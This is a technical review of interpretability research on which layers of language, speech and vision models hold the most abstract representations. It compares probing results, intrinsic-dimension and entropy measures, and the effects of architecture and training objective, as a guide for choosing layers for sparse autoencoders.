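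The first gives a single probe a weighted sum of all the layers and learns the weights $s_\ell$ along with the probe. Its summary is the centre of gravity, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell$. The second trains a series of probes, where probe $\ell$ has access to layers 0 to $\ell$, with layer 0 being the embeddings. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in score from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer is

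$$\frac{\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \Delta_\ell}.$$

Parts of speech come earliest on both measures, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Older language software analyzed these properties in a similar order. The order suggests that more abstract properties emerge later.

However, the expected layer is an average, so it can land on a layer that adds nothing. If only layers 1, 2 and 20 improve the score, by 10, 5 and 5 points, the expected layer is $(10 + 10 + 100)/20 = 6$. The two measures also gave different results, with most of the improvement in layers 1 to 7 but the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow cues are enough for easy examples, so only the hard ones need the later layers.

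The centre of gravity can fall near the middle layers even when the information has no particular location. If all 25 weights, for layers 0 to 24, were equal, the centre would be layer 12. Tenney and colleagues found nearly equal weights for two of the semantic tasks. For tasks like these, a centre near the middle doesn't show that the information peaks there.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined these results in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and concluded that the evidence for a pipeline was inconclusive. Their own probe took account of token position, training round and random seed, and they found stronger regularities across these factors than across layer depth. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from one layer at a time and measured the damage to BERT's final word predictions. With the input words visible, removing parts of speech did the most damage at layer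 11 of 12, although a probe could read parts of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy. This method tests whether BERT uses a property rather than whether the property is present, so the result does not refute the order that Tenney and colleagues found, but it shows that the layer where a property first becomes readable may not be the layer where it matters most.

Other studies give some support for this order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, with the most informative layers generally early in the second half. It also found that useful information was spread across layers, and advised against relying on the output of a single best layer. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, used no task labels and instead measured how unusual each token's activation was at each layer,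 compared with activations from ordinary text. Li then looked for the first layer where an error in the sentence raised this score. Grammatical errors raised it in earlier layers than errors of meaning did. Errors of common sense, at least in RoBERTa, did not raise it at any layer.

Grammar does seem to tend to appear in earlier layers than meaning, since the pattern shows up without trained task probes. The evidence that each kind of meaning belongs to a particular layer is much weaker. Even if BERT's reported order is correct, it has abstraction rising into the later layers, which is not quite what most SAE users mean when they say that middle layers hold more abstract features.

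### Places and dates

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) applied the method to models that predict the next token. Gurnee and Tegmark fed news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks to Llama-2 and Pythia models, saved the activation at the last token of each name or headline, and trained ridge regressions to predict coordinates or dates. The $R^2$ rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. At 60% depth in the largest Llama-2, the $R^2$ was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City. Nonlinear probes performed only slightly better than the linear ones.

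The information first becomes fully readable around the halfway point and stays readable in later layers, so the curve doesn't show that the middle layers are special. Because the curve is flat there, the highest-scoring layer may score highest mostly because of noise. An SAE user who wanted only location features could use these curves to rule out the early layers, but they would be little help in choosing among the rest.

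Letter sequences from the names alone reach an $R^2$ of 0.61 for world places, according to Garg, presumably because spelling is a clue to a name's language. The largest model scores 0.91, which closes $(0.91 - 0.61)/(1 - 0.61)$, or 77%, of the gap between 0.61 and a perfect score of 1, so spelling alone does not explain its result. For New York, letter sequences reach 0.33, about the same as the largest model's score and above the smallest model's 0.22, so that result is little evidence that the models encode more than spelling.

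Gurnee and Tegmark also considered that the model might represent only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn each country's latitude and appear to find a map. To test this, they left entire countries out of training. In the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as weak evidence for a real map, since features for regions that cross national borders could give the same result.

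They also varied the text around each name. Asking explicitly for the location made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably. For headlines, reading the activation at an added full stop worked better than reading it at the last word. The choice of token position can therefore affect the score as much as the choice of layer. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token can draw on the whole text, and a low score at an early layer may mean only that attention has not yet moved the information to the token being probed.

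### Truth and falsehood

Truth is a good test of abstraction because a true statement and a false one can share nearly all their words. Studies differ on which layer is best for detecting it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset. *DePass* (2025) trained logistic regressions on the last token in several Llama and Qwen models and found that accuracy improved with depth, often passing 90% in the middle-to-late layers.

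Several of these studies use Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) chose layer 12 (counting from 0, a relative depth of about 0.4) because the distance between true and false statements was largest there relative to the spread within each group. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) looked for false claims in long step-by-step answers and did best at layer 16. *DePass* found that accuracy was still improving towards the later layers of the instruction-tuned version. These differences presumably come from the data and the measure as much as from the model.

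The best layer for detecting truth also depends on the kind of statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) probed every layer and found that accuracy peaked early for factual statements and later for arithmetic. The paper concludes that no single layer is best for all truth tasks. The later peak for arithmetic makes sense, because a model has to work out a sum before it can represent whether the stated answer is right. More generally, the depth at which a model can represent a statement's truth depends on how much computation the statement requires.

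Some reported peaks are also very shallow. The hallucination study measured its detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random false example above a random correct one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 86.7% at layer 20 and 84.8% at layer 26. The study suggests that late layers shift towards predicting the next token and dilute the abstract representation of truth. That may be right, but the AUC fell by less than two points, so nearly all the information the detector could use at layer 20 was still available at layer 26.

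Surface cues are a smaller problem for truth than for locations. Within most of the truth datasets that Garg checked, predictors based on word and letter sequences did no better than chance. The exceptions were two sets of number comparisons, where they got 97–99% of the answers right. A stricter test is to train a probe on one kind of statement and apply it to another. When Garg trained a text-only predictor on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, while the published probes had scored 97%. This is strong evidence that the models' representation of truth goes beyond wording. Running this kind of transfer test at every layer would be useful, because probes trained and tested on the same dataset do not rule out narrower cues.

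A truth probe could still be detecting the answer that the model is about to give, rather than whether the statement is true. The two conflict when a model follows an instruction to deceive. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) runs layer-by-layer probes under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, which offers a way to separate them.

### Beating the last layer

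In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the output of every layer as a general-purpose representation of a text, rather than probing for a single property. They scored each layer on 32 tasks that involved classifying, clustering and ranking texts. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

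This result is useful to anyone who routinely uses the last layer to represent texts, but it is weaker evidence about abstraction because it compares the best of many intermediate layers with a single last layer. If a model had 32 equally good layers and the differences between them were pure noise, some earlier layer would still beat the last one on about 31 tasks out of 32. The size of the gains and the fairly smooth rise and fall of average scores with depth are better evidence than the number of tasks on which an intermediate layer scores higher.

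The last layer is also a weak baseline. It has to support next-token prediction, which may make it less suited to other tasks, so many layers could outperform it without being especially abstract. Comparing intermediate layers with one another would be a fairer test. A high score on these tasks does not establish abstraction either, since a representation that tracks topic words could classify or cluster many texts quite well.

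Saglam and colleagues found the opposite trend for scientific topics, which became easier to separate towards the final layers. They ran abstracts from six fields, such as physics and statistics, through 11 models that predict the next token. At every layer, they tested whether a flat boundary could separate the last-token activations of each pair of fields. To check whether technical vocabulary explained the result, they masked words, starting with the rarest, and tested the final layers of two models. Most pairs remained separable until they had masked 50–60% of the words, so the separation did not depend only on a few keywords. Computer science and electrical engineering, however, became inseparable at 10%.

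The two studies used different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement. Clustering and ranking depend on which texts are close together overall. Saglam and colleagues needed only one direction that separated two fields, even if it accounted for little of the total variation. Late layers could easily keep such a direction while other information, such as the likely next word, becomes the main influence on the distances between texts.

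Saglam and colleagues found that separability went up and down between neighbouring layers in the Gemma and Mistral models. For Gemma, they attribute this to layers that alternate between attending to nearby tokens and to the whole text. Anyone who samples only a few layers from such a model could mistake these fluctuations for a trend with depth.

### Neighbours that regroup

An experiment on vision-language models shows how closeness and readability can come apart. These models convert an image into vectors and pass them to a language model together with the text. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, showed the models an image and asked them to choose its category from ten lettered options. They shuffled the letters between examples, so a dog might be option A in one prompt and option B in the next. At each layer,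 they took the activation at the last token and found its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other examples. With $N_k(i)$ as the neighbours of example $i$ and $y_i$ as its category, the label overlap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_i],$$

which is the average share of neighbours in the same category.

Averaged over seven datasets, the overlap peaked at 0.9, at a relative depth of about 0.4 in LLaVA-7B and 0.5 in OneVision-4B and InternVL2-8B. In later layers it fell below 0.4, as the examples regrouped by the letter of the correct answer. Two pictures of dogs were close together in the middle of the network but could be far apart near the end if their correct answers were "A" and "B".

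This is some of the clearest evidence for a peak in the middle layers, because the shuffled letters separate the category from the output. The design probably also makes the late decline sharper, since the model has to answer with a letter. If it had to name the animal instead, the representations of the two dogs might well stay similar into later layers.

The category information may remain when the neighbours regroup. Palacios and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct answer on four other question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy levelled off at a relative depth of 0.4 to 0.6, at about the accuracy of the full model, and did not show the same decline. The two tests used different data and labels, so they are not exactly comparable, but their results fit the contrast between distances and single directions.

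For SAEs, the distances may be the better guide. SAEs are trained to minimise squared error, so they tend to capture directions that account for a large share of the variation. A linear probe can succeed using a direction that accounts for very little, which an SAE with a limited number of latents might leave out. If so, the useful range of layers for an SAE could be narrower than the plateau in the probe curve suggests, though these probing results don't test that directly.

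### Rules that transfer between vocabularies

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used a stricter test of abstraction, in which no word from the training examples appears in the test examples. They chose six patterns of repetition, such as ABBA and ABAB, and filled them with words from two vocabularies with no words in common. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. Each vocabulary had 20 prompts per pattern.

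Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to identify the rule from prompts in one vocabulary, tested it on prompts in the other, and then swapped the vocabularies. A probe that relied on specific words would fail this test. As a control, they trained a second set of probes to identify the last visible word. In Qwen3-8B, the main model they studied, the rule probes were most accurate in the middle layers, roughly where the word probes became less accurate. The pattern recurred in other Qwen models and in Llama and Gemma models, though the layer-by-layer curves for Gemma were less regular.

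This comes much closer to the idea of an abstract feature than topic classification does, because the training and test prompts share only a relation between words. But the six rules are very simple, and the three visible words narrow down the answer. For example, the beginning AAB fits only AABA and AABB. A probe that recognised only this partial pattern would be right half the time, compared with one time in six by chance. Only accuracy above 50% would show that the layer held the complete rule from the earlier examples.

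The probes also differ from most SAEs in that Zhang and colleagues trained them on the update each layer adds, $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, rather than on the whole residual stream. The update excludes most of what earlier layers wrote, so the probes give a better idea of where the model writes the rule. But the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so these curves cannot show where the rule or the last visible word stops being available.

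## Comparing layers by their geometry

Geometric measures need no labels, whereas a probe can find only properties labelled in advance. These measures treat a layer's activations as a cloud of points, usually one per token or text, and describe its shape. The two most common are intrinsic dimension and matrix-based entropy. In many language models, intrinsic dimension rises in the middle layers while matrix-based entropy falls, and researchers have interpreted both changes as signs of abstraction.

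### Counting dimensions from nearest neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points is the number of independent quantities needed to describe where a point lies relative to its neighbours. A helix occupies three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the curve is enough to locate any point on it. Similarly, a layer with 4,096 numbers per activation has an intrinsic dimension of about 20 if its activations lie close to a curved 20-dimensional surface.

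The TWO-NN estimator works this out from each point's two nearest neighbours. Suppose that the points near a chosen point are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface, and that its nearest and second-nearest neighbours are at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within a ball of radius $r_2$. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power $d$, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within $r_2/m$ is $m^{-d}$. If $\mu = r_2/r_1$, then

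$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d},$$

and the average of $\ln \mu$ is $1/d$. With $n$ points, the estimate is therefore

$$\hat{d} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}.$$

On a flat sheet, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 65% farther away than its nearest. In 20 dimensions it is only about 5% farther, because nearly all the volume of a 20-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

Real data rarely fit these assumptions. Noise scatters points in every direction over short distances, which inflates the estimate, and the curvature of the surface distorts the estimate over long distances. A newer estimator, GRIDE, compares the distances to the $k$th and $2k$th neighbours instead. Users try many values of $k$ and pick one where the estimate is stable.

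### The peak in dimension

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied GRIDE to five language models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. They recorded the activation at the last token of 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of text. In four of the models, the intrinsic dimension began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly back down by layer 20, or from about 0.2 to 0.6 of the way through the model. In OPT-6.7B, it was high from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another peak near the output, which was usually smaller than the main one but equally high in OLMo.

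The peak seems to depend on what the models have learned about language. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, the dimension stayed low at every layer. In copies of Pythia saved during training, the peak grew as training went on.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues also found that sequences close together at the peak were mostly far apart at the input. They concluded that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation. The measurement doesn't establish this, because information can stay readable even when a sequence's nearest neighbours change. Their probes give better evidence. They did poorly on tests of grammar and meaning in layers before the peak and fairly well in layers after it, with the change falling roughly at the peak. This suggests that the peak marks where this information becomes readable, and later layers may hold it just as well.

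Six smaller models, from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, follow a similar curve. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) recorded about 1,800 token activations per layer from Wikipedia passages and estimated with TWO-NN that the intrinsic dimension peaks at 19.2 to 22.1. That is 1–3% of the 768 to 2,048 dimensions available in the models' activations. Mabrok calls the profile an "hourglass", although it is widest in the middle. The location of the peak is probably more reliable than its height, because a second estimator put the peaks between 23 and 30, and nearest-neighbour methods tend to underestimate high dimensions when they have few points.

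### Meaning and brain activity

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, tested whether the peak falls at the layers that best predict human brain activity. They used fMRI scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories, and recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast. For each layer of nine models, they trained a linear regression to predict the brain responses from that layer's activations for the same material. The table gives the layer where each measure was highest.

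| Model | Layers | Dimension | fMRI prediction | Electrode prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 25 | 29 | 24 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| WavLM-base-plus (speech) | 12 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| WavLM-large (speech) | 24 | 20 | 19 | 22 |
| Whisper-large encoder (speech) | 32 | 30 | 32 | 31 |

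The dimension peak is never more than four layers from the layer that best predicts brain activity. Across the layers of the language models, dimension and brain prediction had a rank correlation of 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for electrodes. These correlations are less impressive than they may seem, because any two smooth curves that rise and fall at about the same depth will correlate strongly. But in Pythia-6.9B the dimension peak moved between layers during training and settled close to the layers that best predict brain activity, so the architecture alone does not explain the match. Next-token prediction performance does not explain it either, because it kept improving up to the last layer.

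The correlations were weaker for speech models, at 0.40 and 0.29. WavLM-base-plus showed no significant correlation. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello found that its brain predictions relied on low-level similarity to the auditory cortex, so good brain prediction is not always a sign of abstraction.

The table also gives little support for choosing the middle layer as a general rule. The peak comes at a relative depth of 0.33 in Pythia-160M and 0.75 in OPT-125M, although both models have 12 layers and are about the same size. In the speech models, the peak ranges from 0.75 to 0.94. Halving or doubling the estimator's $k$ setting also moved the peak by up to four layers in Pythia-410M and Whisper, where the curve is fairly flat.

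Probes decoded meaning best near the dimension peak in both kinds of model, but the tests of meaning differed. In language models, the probes had to detect two swapped words, a noun replaced by a random one, or two clauses in the wrong order. These tests depend on how words fit together, but not on any broad concept. In speech models, the probe predicted a standard vector for the word being spoken, which is close to a token-level property. The late peak in speech models may therefore mark the step from sounds to words, which a text model doesn't need because its tokenizer supplies tokens before the first layer.

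The best layer can also come slightly after the peak. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) gave language models written descriptions of 906 images and used the activations to predict the brain responses of eight people who had seen the images. In the two models they examined most closely, both trained to produce general-purpose text embeddings, prediction was best just after the last high-dimensional phase. The same layers best matched people's judgements of which images were similar, while even later layers best matched the pattern of similarities between responses in place-selective areas of the brain.

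### Matrix-based entropy

Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly a cloud's total squared length is divided among different directions. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one activation in each row. The entries of $ZZ^\top$ are the dot products between every pair of activations, and each of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ is the amount of squared length along one direction. Dividing by the total gives shares $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and the entropy is

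$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The formula has the same form as token distribution entropy, but the shares belong to directions rather than tokens.

For example, suppose a prompt has two tokens with activations $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. The eigenvalues are 9 and 9, the shares are one half each, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the second activation shrinks to $(0, 1)$, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the first activation then grows to $(100, 0)$ while the second stays the same, the eigenvalues are 10,000 and 1 and the entropy falls to about 0.0015 bits.

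Skean and colleagues calculated this entropy over the tokens within each prompt. In Pythia-410M it fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again in later ones. It stayed fairly high throughout BERT, and it varied less across layers in Mamba than in Pythia. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and grew during training. It also appeared in an image model that predicts the next patch of a picture.

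They interpret the dip as the model compressing its input, discarding noise and keeping what matters. But one of their own results suggests that the dip could come from a very large vector already in the residual stream. The outputs of the attention and MLP blocks were only mildly compressed, and the sharp fall appeared only after the model added them to the stream. A very large vector would produce this pattern, whereas filtering the content of each token should probably make the outputs themselves look more compressed.

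### One very large activation

Many language models do have such vectors. The activation of the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text, becomes enormous after a few layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is enough to cause the fall in entropy. The paper shares two authors with the study by Skean and colleagues.

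Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation and $R$ the combined squared length of all the others. The largest eigenvalue is the most squared length that the cloud has along any single direction. The first token's own direction is one candidate, and the squared length along it is $M + \alpha R$, where $\alpha$ is the share of $R$ that lies in that direction. The largest eigenvalue must be at least this big, so its share satisfies

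$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}.$$

If $M$ is 100 times $R$ and $\alpha$ is zero, one direction has at least 99% of the total. For a 100-token prompt, the entropy is then at most about 0.15 bits, out of a possible 6.6 bits. This limit holds whatever the other 99 tokens represent.

Measurements agree with the theory. In Pythia-410M, the jump came at layer 5 regardless of the input, and the measured entropy in later layers almost exactly matched the upper bound. When the researchers removed only the first MLP's update to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits, whereas in the normal model it fell to 0.02. Some models produce the large activation in several stages, and in those models the entropy dip disappeared only when the researchers blocked every stage.

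The large vector also carries little information about the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces it to one layer, where the first token's activation grows abruptly and becomes nearly the same for every input. So most of the fall in entropy comes from one nearly constant vector rather than a summary of the text.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless argue that compression helps explain why the middle layers do well on text-embedding tasks. They place the compressed phase at relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.85 and find that scores peak between 0.25 and 0.75. This overlap is weak evidence, because a phase that covers about two thirds of the network will overlap with almost any peak. Embedding tasks may well benefit from compression of the ordinary tokens, but an entropy calculated with the first token included can hardly measure that compression.

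### How a peak and a valley can coexist

Pythia-6.9B has both a peak in intrinsic dimension and a valley in entropy, so the conflict cannot come only from differences between models. It comes partly from the studies measuring different point clouds. The entropy valley appears in clouds made of all the tokens in one prompt, including the first token, whose activation is very large. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues used only the last token of each sequence, which excludes the first token.

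The choice of measure probably matters at least as much, because Mabrok included every token position and still found a peak. TWO-NN gives each point equal weight and uses only the ratio of two distances, so a few huge activations among 1,800 hardly affect it. Entropy weights each activation by its squared length, so one huge activation can determine the result.

Entropy also counts straight directions, whereas intrinsic dimension accounts for curvature. A helix has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but spreads its squared length over three directions. Linear and curved measures differ in real models too. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello calculated the participation ratio, which measures how many straight directions share the variance. It is defined as $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In Pythia-6.9B it generally rose with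 depth and did not peak in the middle, and its correlation with fMRI prediction was about zero.

These differences do not fully explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found that intrinsic dimension itself falls in the middle layers of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models. Each point in their cloud was one step in a model's answer to one of 50 maths word problems, with at most 30 generated tokens per problem. The points came from a narrow subject, and many shared most of their context. Zhang and colleagues also used a fixed neighbourhood of 20 points, while the GRIDE studies looked for a scale at which the estimate was stable. Narrow data could explain a low dimension overall, but it is less clear why the dimension would fall in the middle layers instead of rising. Estimating the dimension of ordinary text and of generated answers in the same model, with the same method, would help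 settle this.

Model families also differ when the data and the measure are the same. Saglam and colleagues counted how many principal components, the directions with the most variance, accounted for 90% of the variance in the models' representations of physics abstracts. The GPT and Gemma models needed the fewest components in early and final layers, so their middle layers were relatively spread out. Only the Llama models were most compressed in the middle layers.

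### What shape can show without labels

Researchers have interpreted both rises and falls in the dimension of activations as evidence of abstraction. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues attribute a rise to the model building a rich set of linguistic features, while Zhang and colleagues attribute a fall to the model reducing many word sequences to a few compact rules. Both interpretations are plausible, since activations can vary in more ways when the model recognises more properties, and in fewer ways when it ignores wording. But if abstraction can either raise or lower the dimension, neither change is good evidence of abstraction on its own.

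High intrinsic dimension alone is not enough for a layer to predict brain responses well. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello gave each word a random vector and passed it through random nonlinear functions, which produced point clouds with more than 150 intrinsic dimensions. With these, the correlation between predicted and actual fMRI responses levelled off at about 0.04, while the best layers of trained models exceeded 0.1 with fewer dimensions. They conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features and not the reason for good brain prediction.

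They also found that a layer's semantic content can increase without its dimension increasing. Training layer 9 of WavLM-base-plus to predict fMRI responses increased both. Training the same layer to match the activations of Llama 3 8B improved its semantic content and predictions of brain responses but did not increase its dimension.

Compression is not a reliable sign of abstraction either. Saglam and colleagues found that topics became more separable in the late layers of both the GPT and Llama families, even though the two families compressed their activations at different depths.

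Geometry is more informative when the data include a planned comparison. Zhang and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment to compare the activations for the same repetition rules in their two vocabularies. This score is high when two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities between points. It rose in the middle layers, roughly where the accuracy of their rule probes rose. Shared words cannot explain this, so it is much better evidence of abstraction than a change in dimension. However, the comparison requires knowing which sequences follow the same rule, which amounts to having labels.

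Someone choosing a layer for an SAE can use a dimension curve to find, with little compute, depths where the representation changes and a closer look may be worthwhile. The curve does not show how many latents the SAE will need, because a surface with only 20 intrinsic dimensions can bend through hundreds of linear directions, and the SAE has to reconstruct it from linear directions.

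## Why the best depth depends on architecture and training objective

The most abstract layer is near the output in some networks and well before it in others. The usual explanation is that a network's last layers have to produce whatever its training objective requires, which may be abstract, such as a category, or concrete, such as a word or a pixel.

### The argument from inputs and outputs

A language model starts with one vector per token, which identifies the token and contains nothing about the rest of the text. Predicting the next token often depends on the text's meaning, so training favors combining tokens into more abstract features, but the output has to be a token again.

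Suppose a model reads "The opposite of hot is" and its French translation, "Le contraire de chaud est". The prompts mean the same thing, but the next words are "cold" and "froid". Ignoring a final normalisation step, the model gives each token $v$ in its vocabulary a score of $w_v \cdot h_L$, where $h_L$ is the activation after the last layer and $w_v$ is a fixed vector for that token. The English prompt therefore needs

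$$(w_{\text{cold}} - w_{\text{froid}}) \cdot h_L > 0,$$

and the French prompt needs the same quantity to be negative. The two activations may be very similar in the middle of the network, but they have to differ along this direction by the end.

An image classifier's features can keep getting more abstract up to the last layer, because its output doesn't require later layers to return to concrete details. Two photographs of cats should both produce "cat", so training can keep moving their activations closer together from layer to layer.

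The last layers of a language model must add information about wording, but the residual stream can carry that alongside the meaning. Meaning should therefore make up a smaller share of the activation near the output, though a linear probe may still find it there. Abstraction also need not peak halfway through the model. If a 40-layer model could turn meaning into words in its last two layers, layer 38 might be the most abstract.

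Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, found an early version of this pattern. In masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words, each token's activation first gained information about context and lost some of the information about the token's identity, then recovered it in the top layers. In models that predict the next token, activations gradually lost information about the past as they formed a prediction.

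The table gives the argument's predictions for several kinds of network.

| Network | Required output | Where meaning or category should be most prominent |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | A category | The last layers |
| Image generator | Pixels, or noise to subtract | Before the last layers |
| Next-token language model | A token | Before the last layers |
| Masked language model | The hidden token | Before the last layers |
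| Contrastive image encoder | One vector that matches the image's caption | The last layers |

On one account, depth always adds abstraction, so the last layers should be the most abstract in every row. A rival account is that the middle layers mostly repeat the same computation, in which case abstraction should plateau over many layers with no clear peak.

### Image classifiers

In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) ran 90,000 photographs from 300 categories through ResNet152, a 152-layer classifier, and looked for clusters of activations without using the labels. The input had two main clusters, roughly light and dark images, which had disappeared by layer 34. Two new clusters appeared at layer 97, one mostly animals and the other mostly artefacts. These clusters still contained 97% of the images at layer 142.

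Both then broke up within a few layers. By layer 145 there were clusters for groups such as dogs, arachnids and four-wheeled vehicles. By layer 148 there were many more, and some contained a single category, such as piggy banks. At layer 152 there was roughly one cluster per category. After layer 142, the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours in its own category rose from 0.10 to 0.72.

This is what the argument predicts for a classifier. But the network separates animals from artefacts long before it separates dog breeds, so someone who equates abstraction with broad categories could reasonably put the peak of abstraction somewhere between layers 97 and 142. The broad division does remain at the output, where clusters for similar animals are still close together.

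Clusters also form much more suddenly than categories become detectable by linear probes. Probes for the 300 categories improved almost steadily through the network, while probes for animals versus artefacts levelled off around layer 124. An SAE might therefore find directions for some categories well before layer 142, even though images in those categories are not yet close together.

Architecture affects how gradually category clusters form across layers. In AlexNet and VGG19, two older convolutional classifiers, clusters formed only near the end, as in ResNet152. In a Vision Transformer with 24 blocks, some single-category clusters appeared soon after block 8. The share of same-category neighbours was about 0.58 from blocks 15 to 19 and reached 0.75 at the end. Doimo suggests that this is partly because each transformer block already contains several nonlinear steps.

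The last layer is often best for classification, even in vision models that were not trained as classifiers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 90,000 linear probes trained on 15 vision models and 18 datasets, and the best-scoring location was most often in the final layer. But when probes were trained on clean images and tested on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption became more severe. The best depth can therefore change with the test data, even within one network.

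### Image generators

Doimo also studied iGPT, a transformer trained without labels to generate images piece by piece. The share of same-category neighbours rose to 0.35 at layer 20, close to the 0.37 at AlexNet's output, then fell to zero by the end. The Vision Transformer was tested on the same categories and kept them together, although it is also a transformer. The two models differ in other ways, such as image resolution, but their training objectives are the most likely reason for this difference.

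Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps, show a similar pattern. *LayerSync* (2025) reports that the layers of one such model fall into three groups, which handle local features, global features and the final conversion back to the model's output format. Category information peaked before that final group. *Diff-Feat* (2025) tested diffusion models of several depths and found that an intermediate layer was best for classification in each. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) lists further cases from earlier work, including networks that learned to colour black-and-white photographs and a generative video model.

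A stronger test changes the training target but keeps the type of network the same. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares models that predict the clean image with models that predict a combination of image and noise. Probes could read an image's category much better from the models that predict the clean image. Presumably a model that outputs noise must devote more of its activations to carrying that noise through the network. When the models worked on features instead of pixels, using features from an existing vision model called DINOv2, the category remained easy to read with either target. The form of the data seems to matter too, since DINOv2 features are already fairly abstract.

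### Contrastive and masked encoders

A contrastive image encoder learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the best layers of such an encoder for many tasks were well before the output, even though the output summarizes the whole image and so, by the argument, overall meaning should be strongest there. They compared their encoder with one trained mainly to write captions and one trained to represent spatial detail. In all three, performance on some tasks peaked in intermediate layers and then dropped. In their own encoder, the drop was smaller for tasks closer to the training objective.

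Object detection was one of the tasks with the sharpest drop. It requires knowing where things are, which a caption seldom specifies. An early peak for detection is therefore better evidence for the more general claim that the last layers specialise in the required output, and is not a peak in abstraction.

Bolya and colleagues also changed their training recipe one step at a time and measured detection at every layer. The full set of changes improved the best layer by almost 10 points, but the last layer stopped improving after the first change. Adding a block to combine the final activations into one summary vector moved the best layer deeper. They concluded that about six layers at the end of one model served mainly to build the summary vector. The best relative depth can thus depend on how much of that vector is built in the numbered layers rather than in a separate output block.

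In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested 25 fairly small text models on 13 datasets. Masked language models usually did best in the later middle layers, as the argument predicts. Contrastive sentence encoders did best at the final layer when the researchers read only a summary token at the start of the text, but at an early layer when they averaged all the tokens. Across all the models, the best layer was early in 61% of runs that used averaging and late in 67% of runs that used the summary token.

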